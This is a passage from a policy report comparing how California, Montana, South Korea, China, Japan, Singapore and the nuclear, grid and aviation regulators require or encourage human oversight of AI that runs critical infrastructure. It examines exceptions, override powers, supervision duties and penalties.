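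- A summary of the findings went to the Department of Technology.

The bill gave the department no power to reject an assessment and set no penalty for an agency that broke the rules. A confidentiality clause left over from the deleted reporting scheme restricted what the Office of Emergency Services could disclose, although the summaries now went to a different department.

### The cost, and the end of the bill

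In spring 2025 the Department of Technology expected to spend about $933,000 a year. By August it wanted three permanent staff and $1.8 million for the first year, then $1.5 million a year. The Office of Emergency Services estimated that six full-time staff, their training, and software would cost $4.6 million in the first year, then $2.6 million a year. The state's fire service could not give a figure, though it already had people overseeing its AI. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) estimated that costs for all the agencies using AI could total tens of millions of dollars a year.

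That total was highly uncertain, because nobody knew how many systems the bill covered. The real-time monitoring may account for much of the total. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a screen around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. One person could monitor several systems at once, which would save money but leave less attention for each.

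On 20 August 2025, the appropriations committee put SB 833 on its suspense file, where costly bills wait for a joint decision. It postponed the hearing planned for 29 August and took no further action for almost a year. On 13 August 2026 it held the bill, six weeks after agencies were supposed to start complying. The official history gives no reason. Cost is the obvious explanation, since the committee's job is to examine spending and the privacy committee had thought the industry's main objection was gone.

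Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *2026 Legislative and Budget Packages* (2026) does not list SB 833 among the McNerney bills that the governor signed. The two-year legislative session ended on 30 November 2026, so the bill can no longer pass, and anyone who wants to revive the proposal will have to introduce a new bill.

### Would the exception have swallowed the rule?

The bill needed some exception to prior approval, because nobody can approve an action that has to happen within milliseconds. But McNerney changed the exception considerably between March and July 2025.

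| | March version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems could qualify | Existing automated decision systems critical to state infrastructure | Any AI system the bill covered, including new ones |
| The test | Oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised the system | Prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the AI system's operation |
| Who decided | Not specified | The agency's own oversight staff |
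| What the agency still had to do | Training and annual assessment, but no monitoring or approval | Real-time monitoring, periodic review, training and annual assessment |

The July exception was easier to use but left more protection in place. The privacy committee wanted agencies to have the flexibility to adapt their oversight to their own circumstances. However, the exception applied when approval would disrupt the operation of the AI system, rather than the service to the public. Waiting for a person nearly always disrupts a system designed to act by itself, even if the road or dam would be safe in the meantime.

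If AI retimed the traffic lights at 100 junctions every two minutes, it would make 3,000 changes an hour. Approving them would take more than eight people, even at ten seconds each, so an agency would reasonably use the exception. The bill would have changed little where AI recommends closing a road and a person has to carry this out, because approval is already part of the process. Prior approval would have mattered most for slow but serious actions that AI could take alone, such as releasing water from a dam, where an agency could hardly call a few minutes' delay substantially disruptive.

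Even this protection had a gap, because the exception applied to whole systems rather than individual actions. Suppose an AI system makes hundreds of small adjustments to a dam's gates each day and occasionally orders a large release. Approving every adjustment would be disruptive, so the agency could replace approval with periodic review for the entire system, including the large releases. The guidance on AI agents from Australia, the United States and their partners avoids this problem by tying approval to high-impact actions.

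The agency's own staff would also have decided when the exception applied, without having to give the Department of Technology their reasons or obtain its consent. The annual assessment might have exposed an abuse, but the same staff would have written it. An earlier survey gives some reason for caution about self-assessment. The department asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, and all 198 that replied said no. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found this hard to reconcile with the agencies' widespread use of AI. The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because the survey's definition covered decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as access to housing or credit, and traffic lights might not qualify. But agencies that can read a definition narrowly to avoid work could presumably read an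 exception broadly for the same reason.

For AI that frequently acts by itself, then, the exception would have effectively removed the approval requirement. The agency would still have needed someone to monitor the system in real time, but the bill never required that this person be able to stop or override the AI. That omission would not have mattered while the approval rule applied, because approval includes the power to refuse. Under the exception, however, an agency could have complied with a trained employee who watched the AI make a mistake and had no means to intervene. That falls short of human oversight as most of the international texts describe it.

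A better exception would have covered only actions whose delay would endanger people or the service. It would also have required a working override and required agencies to send their reasons to the Department of Technology.

### The second attempt, for electricity and gas companies

McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 1011, which covered electricity and gas utilities. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the bill would have required testing before use, notice to workers, and retraining before any layoffs. As introduced, it would also have required utilities to enable qualified staff to override or change an automated decision (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, *SB 1011*, 2026), a power missing from SB 833.

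By May the bill had changed to direct the state's utilities regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, to adopt standards by 2028, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026). The standards would have had to include human review and approval of any AI that was high-risk, safety-sensitive or likely to have a material effect on operations. Utilities would have filed plans showing how they complied, and the commission could have banned a model that threatened safe, affordable or reliable service. Publicly owned utilities would have had to adopt policies consistent with the standards.

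This was a better design than SB 833's, because a regulator with engineers could have decided which actions needed approval and changed the list as the technology developed. The analysis suggests that the commission might have to judge uses case by case. It also describes the gap the bill was meant to fill, which is that the commission has broad powers over utilities and detailed safety rules for their equipment but no rules specifically for AI, and may not know which models all the utilities use.

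Opponents argued that the commission was not equipped to regulate AI and might obstruct useful tools. The California Chamber of Commerce said the definition of AI was so broad that it would probably cover outage management and power plant control systems that utilities had used for decades. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to SB 833, which used much the same definition. The broader the definition, the more a law must rely on exceptions to exempt ordinary software. A group of publicly owned utilities in southern California objected that it would have to write a policy even if its members used no AI.

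McNerney also lost votes by seeking to regulate utilities. In committee, Senators Brian Jones, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Kelly Seyarto supported SB 833 but voted against SB 1011. Oversight may not have been their reason, since labour unions sponsored SB 1011 and it also protected jobs. The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. McNerney had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

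McNerney succeeded with another bill, SB 947, which the governor signed in September. It prevents AI from firing or disciplining workers on its own. California has no comparable general rule requiring human involvement when AI does the work of a control-room operator.

### Montana's risk policy

Montana's governor signed Senate Bill 212 on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, had introduced it in January under a title that included "shutdown capabilities" for AI-controlled infrastructure (*Senate Bill No. 212*, Montana Legislature, 2025). That version would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", as quoted in MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*.

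The original bill also required the operator to consider what disruption shutting down the AI might cause, and to have a fallback for running the facility without it, reviewed and tested every year (Montana Legislature, 2025). This was close to what a control room needs, and in some ways better than SB 833. It would have let the AI act quickly while ensuring that people could take over.

Legislators removed all of this before passing the bill. As enacted, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires anyone who deploys a critical AI system that wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

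Unlike SB 833, the act covers private companies, but it does not require anyone to monitor the AI, approve its actions or be able to stop it. The operator has to write the policy only "after deploying the system", with no deadline, and need not submit it to anyone. The act provides no penalty. An operator that takes the recommended frameworks seriously may well appoint an overseer, but an operator can also consider them, appoint no one and still comply.

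The law's scope is also unclear. An AI system is critical if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the act does not define that phrase. It exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks in much the same terms as the EU's AI Act. It also exempts technology that gives people information or recommendations in natural language, provided a usage policy forbids unlawful content. A chatbot that advised operators on chlorine doses would probably be exempt, although CISA is especially wary of using language models for safety decisions.

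The rest of the act could make stricter rules harder to introduce. It protects a "right to compute", so any government restriction on the private use of computing, including machine learning, must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. If a Montana city or state agency wanted a person to approve certain AI actions at a private waterworks, it would have to show that nothing less restrictive would protect the public. The waterworks could reply that the Legislature had already chosen a less restrictive measure, a risk policy. The city or agency could reasonably answer that a policy nobody checks may not protect anyone, but it might have to win that argument in court before it could require human approval. Lawmakers in New Hampshire and Ohio also proposed right-to-compute measures in 2025.

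## South Korea, China and Japan: operator duties, state supervision and voluntary guidance

Since 22 January 2026, South Korea's AI Basic Act has required companies that supply high-impact AI, including AI for energy and drinking water, to have people manage and supervise it. Lawmakers in California and Montana considered a similar duty and then dropped it. The South Korean penalties are small, and the duty may not cover the utility that staffs the control room. China has no such general duty, but it holds the heads of infrastructure companies accountable to the state for security. Japan and Singapore rely mainly on voluntary guidance.

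### Which Korean systems are high-impact

An AI system is high-impact if it works in an area that the Act lists and could significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. In CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the law, four of the areas concern infrastructure:

- the supply of energy
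- the production of drinking water
- the safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities
- the major operations and management of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems

Korea's Energy Act defines energy as fuel, heat and electricity, so gas and district heating count as well as the power grid. The AI Basic Act's list of high-impact areas does not include telecommunications or data centres. The government can add areas by decree, but the Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on operators' duties (*고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*) lists only the ten specific areas already in the AI Basic Act. That Act also covers the "production" of drinking water, which clearly includes a treatment plant, but perhaps not AI that controls the pressure in the pipes beyond it.

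Whether the possible effect is significant is more open to argument. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft classification guideline, lists two main factors: how essential the threatened right or interest is, and how much the AI raises the risk to it. Under the draft, companies should also consider the system's purpose, functions and setting, including its positive effects and social acceptability. Weighing benefits at this stage is odd, because a dosing system that improves the water on most days can still make it unsafe on another, so its benefits do not reduce the need for a supervisor.

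K-water's treatment system would still meet both tests fairly easily, since it helps to produce drinking water and a badly wrong dose could make people ill. The EU's high-risk category is harder to apply to it, because that category requires an infrastructure system to be a safety component. Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) compares the two definitions.

Korean companies classify their own systems and may choose to ask the ministry to confirm the result. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* notes that the courts would ultimately resolve disputes. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* (2026), a checklist for companies, suggests recording how severe, likely and reversible the possible harm is, along with the evidence and the reviewer's name. Without such a record, an inspector would have little to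 examine beyond the company's conclusion.

### Who has to supervise the AI

The Act imposes its duties on two kinds of AI business operator. An AI developer develops AI and provides it to others. An AI-using business operator uses a developer's AI to provide an AI product or service. One company can be both. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that users, who receive the product or service, have no duties.

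A waterworks that buys a dosing system is hard to place in these categories. It looks like a user because it receives an AI product. It provides the public with water, whereas the ministry's guideline describes an AI service as one that makes AI available for people to use. On this reading, the supplier must provide for human supervision, perhaps by building in an emergency stop, but the Act does not oblige the waterworks to have anyone ready to intervene. A utility that builds AI solely for its own plants might also have no duty to provide for human supervision, because an organization counts as a developer only if it provides its AI to someone else.

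The guideline also supports the opposite reading. When asked whether a company that buys a system and simply operates it needs a risk management plan, the ministry answers that AI-using business operators need one too. It evidently expects some buyers to have duties, but it assumes that the company is an AI-using business operator and does not explain when a utility becomes one. The examples in the chapter on human supervision concern British prescription forms, LinkedIn's monitoring of its models and a video system for job interviews; one from a waterworks would have helped. The EU avoids the problem by defining a deployer as the body that uses the AI.

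Where a developer and an AI-using business operator both have duties, the decree that implements the Act lets the operator rely on what the developer has already done on risk management, explanations and user protection, unless the operator significantly changes the system. The operator cannot rely on the developer for human supervision. This is sensible because a developer can rarely watch someone else's plant. The operator can ask the developer for the documents it needs, but the developer only has to make an effort to cooperate.

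A company that builds a high-impact system on top of a general-purpose model becomes a developer itself. A utility's engineering contractor could therefore take on a developer's duties by connecting a commercial language model to a control system.

### What Korean supervision consists of

The Act requires "human management and supervision" without defining it. The decree makes companies publish the name and contact details of the person who supervises each high-impact system, at their premises or online, and keep records of their measures for five years. This makes it harder for a company to claim that someone was in charge without saying who. But a public list of the people who supervise a grid's AI would also help an attacker. The decree lets companies withhold trade secrets but has no similar exception for security.

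A ministerial notice sets out the details. While developing the system, companies must set criteria for when people intervene and provide a way to do so, such as an emergency stop that immediately halts the AI or changes what it is doing. Once the system is running, they must plan regular checks for errors and declining performance, and train people in what the AI can and cannot do.

The notice uses the word "must", but Article 34 of the Act only authorises the minister to recommend that companies follow the notice. A supplier whose system has no emergency stop could therefore argue that it supervises the system in some other way. The ministry could reply that no other way is adequate for that system, but it would have to show a breach of the Act, not just of the notice. The guideline has even less force, because the ministry states in the text that it is not legally binding.

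According to the guideline, developers should design a system so that people can recognise abnormal results and intervene. The system might raise an alarm when a value crosses a threshold and prompt a person to review or approve the next step. AI-using business operators need the authority and tools to pause or restart the system, disable particular functions and examine its logs. The ministry also adapts the advice to open-source models. A company that trained its own model can base the criteria for intervention on internal signals such as confidence scores, whereas a company using someone else's should watch for abnormal outputs.

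The guideline lets companies choose constant or occasional human involvement depending on the risk. An existing employee can supervise the AI alongside other work if the criteria and authority for immediate intervention are clear. A small waterworks would probably struggle to meet a stricter requirement. But an employee who is busy elsewhere may not be able to intervene immediately, and the guideline sets no response time and no limit on how many systems one person can supervise.

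A sample form in the guideline shows how this choice could go wrong. The company scores the severity and the likelihood of an accident from 1 to 5 and adds the two numbers:

| Total | Rating |
|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | Critical |
| 8 | High |
| 7 | Moderate (the form simply calls it "risk") |
| 5 or 6 | Low |
| 4 or less | Very low |

An accident of the greatest severity and the lowest likelihood scores 5 + 1 = 6, which is a low risk. A trivial fault that happens all the time gets the same score (1 + 5). If the score determined the level of supervision, AI that could black out a city once in decades would be supervised no more closely than AI that misfiles a report every day. The form is only a template and companies define the steps of each scale themselves, so a utility could classify any accident of the greatest severity as high-risk. It should, because rare disasters are much of the reason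 for having a supervisor.

The form also gives an example in which a person takes over from the AI when its output keeps exceeding a safety limit, or when a human or automated monitor detects that the system is out of control. On a power grid, taking over at that point could easily be too late.

In August 2026, the South Korean government's national AI ethics principles, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙*, listed excessive dependence on AI and the weakening of human autonomy among their concerns. The principles are shared values for everyone who develops or uses AI, so they may influence a utility that the Act does not bind, but they do not require it to appoint anyone.

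### Korean penalties and the grace period

According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the ministry can investigate a company that fails to supervise high-impact AI and order it to correct the problem or suspend the activity. The company faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) only if it disobeys the order. The ministry can impose the same fine without a prior order on a company that does not tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact AI.

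South Korea's duties have applied since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement. During the grace period, the ministry investigates only in extremely exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. Investigating only after someone has died is too late, because human supervision is supposed to prevent deaths.

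Civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry complained that it would make Korean AI less competitive, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*. The groups are right about the fines, which are trivial for a power company. An order to suspend the AI is a much greater threat, because the company might have to bring back staff and manual procedures it had given up.

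### China: guidance on control, binding duties on security

China's best-known text on controlling AI, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, is guidance. It comes from TC260, a technical committee that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's most influential AI standards body. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) reports that the framework calls for trustworthy uses of AI that avoid uncontrollable risks to human survival and development. The framework also lists the misuse of critical infrastructure as a security risk.

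The first version, from 2024, gave control rooms more direct advice. It recommended that users in key sectors avoid relying entirely on AI for decisions, record when staff reject an AI decision, analyse why the two decisions differed, and be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident. The record of rejections is particularly useful because a supervisor who has rejected nothing for a year either has an excellent system or is approving its decisions out of habit, and the utility needs to know which. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the new version replaces this whole section with technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life. Neither version carries penalties.

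China's binding rules mostly concern network security. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes a new article on AI that directs the state to support research, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not require a utility to have a person approve or monitor what its AI does.

A utility's own duties come from other parts of the law and from the State Council's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure. These regulations cover important networks and information systems in energy, transport, water, communications and several other sectors, if damage to them could seriously harm national security, the economy or the public. Sector regulators decide which systems qualify and notify the operators. Each operator then has several duties:

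- The head of the organisation takes overall responsibility for protecting the system.
- A dedicated security department monitors it, prepares for emergencies and trains staff.
- The operator checks the background of the department's head and of people in key posts.
- It tests and assesses the system's security at least once a year.
- It reports major incidents and threats to the sector regulator and the police.

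The amendment raised the fines. If an operator breaches its security duties and critical infrastructure loses its main functions, the operator must pay between 2 million and 10 million yuan (up to about $1.4 million). The managers and staff directly responsible must each pay between 200,000 and 1 million yuan, so an individual in China can face a much larger fine than a company in South Korea.

However, these fines punish security failures rather than poor oversight of AI. The law plainly applies if an attacker gets into a waterworks and alters its dosing model, but if the model sets the wrong dose without any interference, the regulator would have to link the mistake to a breach of a security duty. China's Work Safety Law might be a better fit because it makes the head of a company responsible for safe production in general, but it does not specify what a person must be able to do with an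 AI system.

Rules on research ethics address AI more directly. Under measures that took effect in December 2023, a project to develop a highly autonomous decision system for uses that endanger safety or health needs an ethics review, followed by a second examination by experts. The reviewers consider, among other things, whether the system is reliable and controllable. This requires human scrutiny before the system is built, much like setting limits in advance, but it does not ensure that a trained operator will still be at the controls years later.

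In September 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, and the National Energy Administration published a plan that encourages utilities and other energy companies to use more AI. By 2027 the two agencies want at least five specialised large models in extensive use in industries such as power grids, power generation, coal, and oil and gas, along with at least ten demonstration projects. The uses include forecasting supply and demand and supporting decisions on grid control. The plan is a policy document without penalties, but state-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid, so it carries more weight with them than similar advice would with a private utility.

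The operator in a Chinese control room therefore answers to the company, whose head answers to the sector regulator, the police and often the state as owner. This gives senior managers a strong reason to take security seriously, but its effect on oversight is less certain. An operator who overrides the AI may have to justify the decision to managers with adoption targets. The Polish employment advisers faced similar pressure when their managers discouraged them from overriding an algorithm. But managers who could be personally fined after a serious failure may want operators to be cautious. No public evidence shows which pressure is stronger.

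### Japan: a duty to cooperate

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. Businesses that use AI must try to make their work more efficient with it and must cooperate with government measures. The Act sets no fines for failing to cooperate, and it does not require human oversight.

It defines these businesses broadly to include anyone who uses AI in business activities, as well as companies that sell AI products or services, so a waterworks with its own dosing model is clearly covered. The government can collect information, study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and give businesses guidance and advice. A utility that ignored the advice might suffer in public opinion or in its dealings with officials, but it would not break any specific duty to supervise its AI.

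Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in April 2024, describe what good oversight involves. Under these voluntary guidelines, developers, providers and business users should ensure that people can control an AI system, with monitoring and intervention where necessary. The appropriate level of control depends on the system's purpose and on how serious and likely the possible harm is. In December 2025 the government added a shorter set of guidelines under the AI Promotion Act, which also carry no penalties.

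Japan has more specific guidance for petroleum and chemical plants. Three government bodies published guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety in 2020 and revised them in 2021. The guidelines' examples of AI use include predicting how quickly pipes will wear thin, detecting early signs of faults and optimising operations. A company works out how reliable the AI must be partly from how severe an accident could be and partly from whether a person could avert it. The AI must be more reliable when a person can do less to avert the accident.

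This is a sensible way to treat a system that acts too fast for anyone to correct. But it also lets a company accept less reliable AI by claiming that its operators will catch the mistakes. If the operators often miss them, the plant has less reliable AI and no real safeguard. The company should therefore test the operators as well as the AI before it relies on them.

Japan's AI Promotion Act has no penalties, but laws on electricity, railways and water still regulate the country's infrastructure. Under a 2022 economic security law, the government can also screen important equipment in key infrastructure before companies install it. The screening is meant to stop sabotage from abroad. It could reveal that a supplier has remote access to a grid's control software, but it does not determine who monitors the software after installation.

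### Singapore: checkpoints for AI agents

Singapore's voluntary guidance is more specific about what people should do. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework is for any organisation that deploys AI agents, whether it built or bought them. It has four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping people use the agents responsibly.

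An organisation should first limit what an agent can access and do. It then decides where the agent must stop for human approval, most obviously before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when the agent behaves unusually. A water company, for example, might let an agent draft a maintenance schedule alone but require approval to take a pump out of service. It might also require approval if an agent that normally reschedules two or three pumps at once proposed to reschedule fifty.

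The framework also recommends that approval requests be short but give enough context that the reviewer does not have to reconstruct the agent's reasoning from a long log. Organisations should train reviewers to recognise common failures, and should regularly check whether their oversight works. These checks go further than the Korean notice, which requires a way to intervene but does not require companies to check whether their supervisors notice errors.

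The approach suits agents that work through distinct steps, such as planning repairs or ordering parts. It is much less suitable for a controller that adjusts a valve every few minutes, where oversight has to rely mainly on limits set in advance.

The guidance has no penalties of its own. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act does bind the owners of designated critical systems in eleven sectors, including energy, water and transport, but its purpose, as in China, is to protect those systems from cyber threats. An owner could comply fully and still let an agent take irreversible actions without approval.

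### The four approaches compared

| | Coverage | Who has the duty | What people must do | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | High-impact AI in listed areas, including energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport | AI developers and AI-using business operators; utilities that only use AI may be exempt | Supervise the AI; the notice adds criteria for intervention, a way to intervene, checks and training | Order to correct or suspend; up to 30 million won for disobeying it; grace period until at least January 2027 |
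| China | Designated critical information infrastructure; the Framework covers AI generally | The infrastructure operator and its head | Protect, test and report on the system; human control of AI is mostly guidance | Up to 10 million yuan for the operator and 1 million for individuals, for security failures |
| Japan | AI in any business activity | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | Cooperate with the government; human control is voluntary | None under the AI Promotion Act |
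| Singapore | AI agents in any organisation | No legal duty under the framework | Approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions (voluntary) | None under the framework |

Only South Korea has made human supervision of AI in energy and water a general legal duty. The duty's main weakness is the exemption for users. This matters more than the size of the fine, because even a large fine would not help if the company running the plant had no duty. The ministry could remove much of the doubt about who is exempt by stating in its guideline that a utility using high-impact AI to run a public service counts as an AI-using business operator. If the courts disagreed, the National Assembly would have to amend the Act.

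China has the opposite problem. The operator of a designated power grid is clearly responsible for it, and the personal fines are high enough to matter, but the binding rules do not specify what control-room staff must be able to do with the AI. A rule that combined China's clear assignment of responsibility with Singapore's approval checkpoints would be stronger than what either country has now.

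## Nuclear, electricity and aviation regulators that already require a qualified person

South Korea's AI Basic Act may not require a waterworks to put anyone in charge of its AI, but the country's Waterworks Act requires treatment plants to employ qualified operations managers. Much of the human oversight in infrastructure comes from such safety rules, which are older than any AI law and apply whether or not a system is called AI. The most demanding rules are in nuclear power, electricity transmission and aviation.

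### Who may run a reactor

In the United States, only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may operate a reactor's controls, the mechanisms that directly change its power. Candidates take a written exam and an operating test, partly on a simulator. The licence lasts six years, during which operators must pass an operating test every year and a written exam every two years. Whenever the reactor is running, a licensed operator must be at the controls and a senior operator must be in the control room.

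Senior operators have more authority than most people who oversee AI. In an emergency, they can approve an action that breaks the plant's licence conditions if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would obviously protect it as well. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months, so some of these details may be changing.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) certifies individual operators. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) leaves this to the company that runs the site, which must appoint suitably qualified and experienced people and authorise those who control the most important operations. If ONR considers someone unfit, it can make the company remove them.

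Some faults develop too fast for an operator to respond, so reactors also have a protection system that shuts them down automatically. ONR's inspectors expect designers to automate any protective action needed within about 30 minutes of a fault. Operators should be able to start such an action but not cancel a correct one.

ONR has therefore taken a position on how much time a person needs and when a machine may block a human command, which the international texts on AI leave open. A half-hour limit would be far too strict for a power grid, where operators routinely deal with overloads in minutes, but a grid regulator could set a shorter one.

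### What three nuclear regulators think about AI

Canada's CNSC, the UK's ONR and the US NRC had worked together informally on new technologies since March 2022, according to CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. This work led to their *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which is neither a requirement nor official guidance. One regulator may still reject a use of AI that another has accepted.

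The regulators sort AI by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the system acts. When AI helps engineers design a safety system, a hidden error could be serious, but people can check the output before using it, and the regulators want a robust process for those checks. When AI controls the reactor, people may not be able to check its output in time, so either the AI has to work properly or a more reliable system has to contain its failures.

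Even AI that seems harmless can add risk. In one of the paper's examples, AI analyses a plant's turbine data and recommends skipping some maintenance. The turbine then cuts out more often, which shuts down the reactor and puts more demands on its protection system.

Engineers estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplying how often the plant needs its protection system by the chance that the system fails each time. If the plant needs it once in ten years and it fails one time in 1,000, the estimate is one accident in 10,000 years. If the AI's advice doubles the number of shutdowns, the estimate rises to one in 5,000 years, even though the protection system is unchanged.

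The European Commission's draft guidelines treat a similar case differently, classing AI that predicts pipeline maintenance as not high-risk if separate safety systems keep working. The nuclear regulators' approach is more convincing, because a backup that has to act more often will fail more often.

This calculation is much harder for the AI itself. In 2024 the regulators knew of no way to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. A plant's safety therefore has to come from the design around the AI, such as conventional software that keeps the AI's output within a safe range. The regulators also prefer the simplest technology that works, and think the consequences of failure may be too severe to justify AI for some uses. They are more relaxed about AI that takes over hazardous work in a sealed glove box, because it can spare workers a dose of radiation at little extra risk.

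Operators can memorise the logic circuits behind a conventional control panel and compare one instrument with another, so they usually notice when something is wrong. With many AI systems they can't do either, so they may second-guess everything the AI does, or trust it so completely that they stop monitoring it and are no longer an effective backup.

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest training operators to recognise AI failures, take control and later hand it back. They also suggest keeping a minimum qualification for jobs that AI assists. Without one, a company may be tempted to hire less experienced people once software does the hard part of the work.

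None of the three regulators appears to have issued binding rules specifically on AI since then. The NRC's follow-up is the easiest to trace. The NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* describes a meeting on how existing regulations apply to AI, held less than two weeks after the paper came out, partly to prepare for safety reviews of future AI applications. The NRC also announced a later workshop on its AI strategy, its own use of AI and the industry's experience. In December 2024, briefing slides from WINS (2024), a nuclear security institute, still listed further joint activities by the three regulators as proposals.

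### Certified grid operators

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and most of Canada. In the United States, a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. Companies that run the grid must staff their real-time control desks with people who hold a NERC certificate. These people must pass an exam to earn the certificate and complete continuing training to renew it every three years.

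The standards also give these companies the power to act. A transmission operator must keep its part of the grid reliable, by acting itself or instructing others. A power station or neighbouring utility that receives an instruction has to follow it unless doing so is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal.

The control-room staff must also have authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of their monitoring and analysis tools. If an AI tool counts as one of these, the staff could stop the IT department from taking it offline for an update during a storm. Few AI laws give a system's users that much control over when others may change it.

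These rules don't require a person to approve each command. For decades, automatic controls have adjusted the output of North American power stations every few seconds while operators watched. An American grid company could probably run an autopilot like Swissgrid's under the same rules if certified operators were on duty and the grid stayed within its limits.

In the EU, a 2017 regulation on running the grid requires transmission companies to train and certify their real-time control staff. Nobody without a certificate may work unsupervised in a control room. A certificate lasts up to five years, although the company can extend it. The company also sets the required level of competence and assesses staff itself, whereas NERC has a common exam. Local assessment lets a company test staff on its own grid and AI tools, but it also lets a company that is short of staff set its own standard.

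NERC has addressed AI in a white paper on real-time operations. The American Public Power Association, a trade body, reports that the paper describes a rush of new products for an increasingly complex power system. The paper creates no duties for utilities, which answer to NERC only for its standards.

AI tools are arriving in grid control rooms. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine-learning systems that give operators real-time recommendations to help them decide faster at critical moments. A NERC certificate shows that someone knows how to run a grid, but not that they can tell when a particular model is wrong. NERC's training standard requires each company to list its own real-time tasks and train operators to perform them. This could help, but only if the company lists checking the AI's recommendations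 as one of those tasks.

### Aviation: from assistance to autonomy

Pilots and air traffic controllers need licences, and the captain has final authority over the aircraft. On large airliners, a system failure that would cause a catastrophe must also be so unlikely that regulators expect it less than once in a billion flight hours, whether or not the system uses AI. Testing alone could hardly show that an AI system meets this limit, since 1,000 aircraft each flying 4,000 hours a year would take 250 years to fly a billion hours.

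The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most regulators in describing what people should do as AI takes over more of the work. Its roadmap and 2024 concept paper set out three levels, each with two parts.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Collects or analyses information | Decides and acts |
| 1B: assistance | Helps to choose between options | Decides and acts |
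| 2A: cooperation | Carries out tasks under the person's direction | Directs the AI, monitors it and keeps full authority |
| 2B: collaboration | Shares the work and makes some decisions itself | Supervises and can take over |
| 3A: supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts within built-in safeguards | Steps in when alerted and can override the AI |
| 3B: unsupervised advanced automation | Decides and acts | Cannot override the AI during operation |

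At Level 1, the AI recommends and a person does the rest. AIN (2024), an aviation news service, quotes EASA's description of Level 2 as systems that "automatically take decisions under human oversight", which mostly means a human on the loop. At Level 3B, nobody oversees the AI while it operates. This could still be the safest arrangement for a system that lands an aircraft after its pilot has lost consciousness.

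The scale shows when authority passes from the person to the machine. "Human oversight" by itself could describe anything from Level 1B to Level 3A. A controller at Level 1B who chooses between two suggested routes is busy all the time, while someone at Level 3A may have nothing to do for hours.

EASA's rules on AI are still at the proposal stage. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and gives technical guidance on testing AI, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the guidance into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA (2026) still described the first as a proposed amendment when it presented its approach to aviation officials from Asia and the Pacific in September 2026.

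These proposals matter because most of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules. Article 14's human oversight requirements therefore apply to aircraft indirectly, through EASA, which can adapt them to flight, where stopping in mid-air is not safe.

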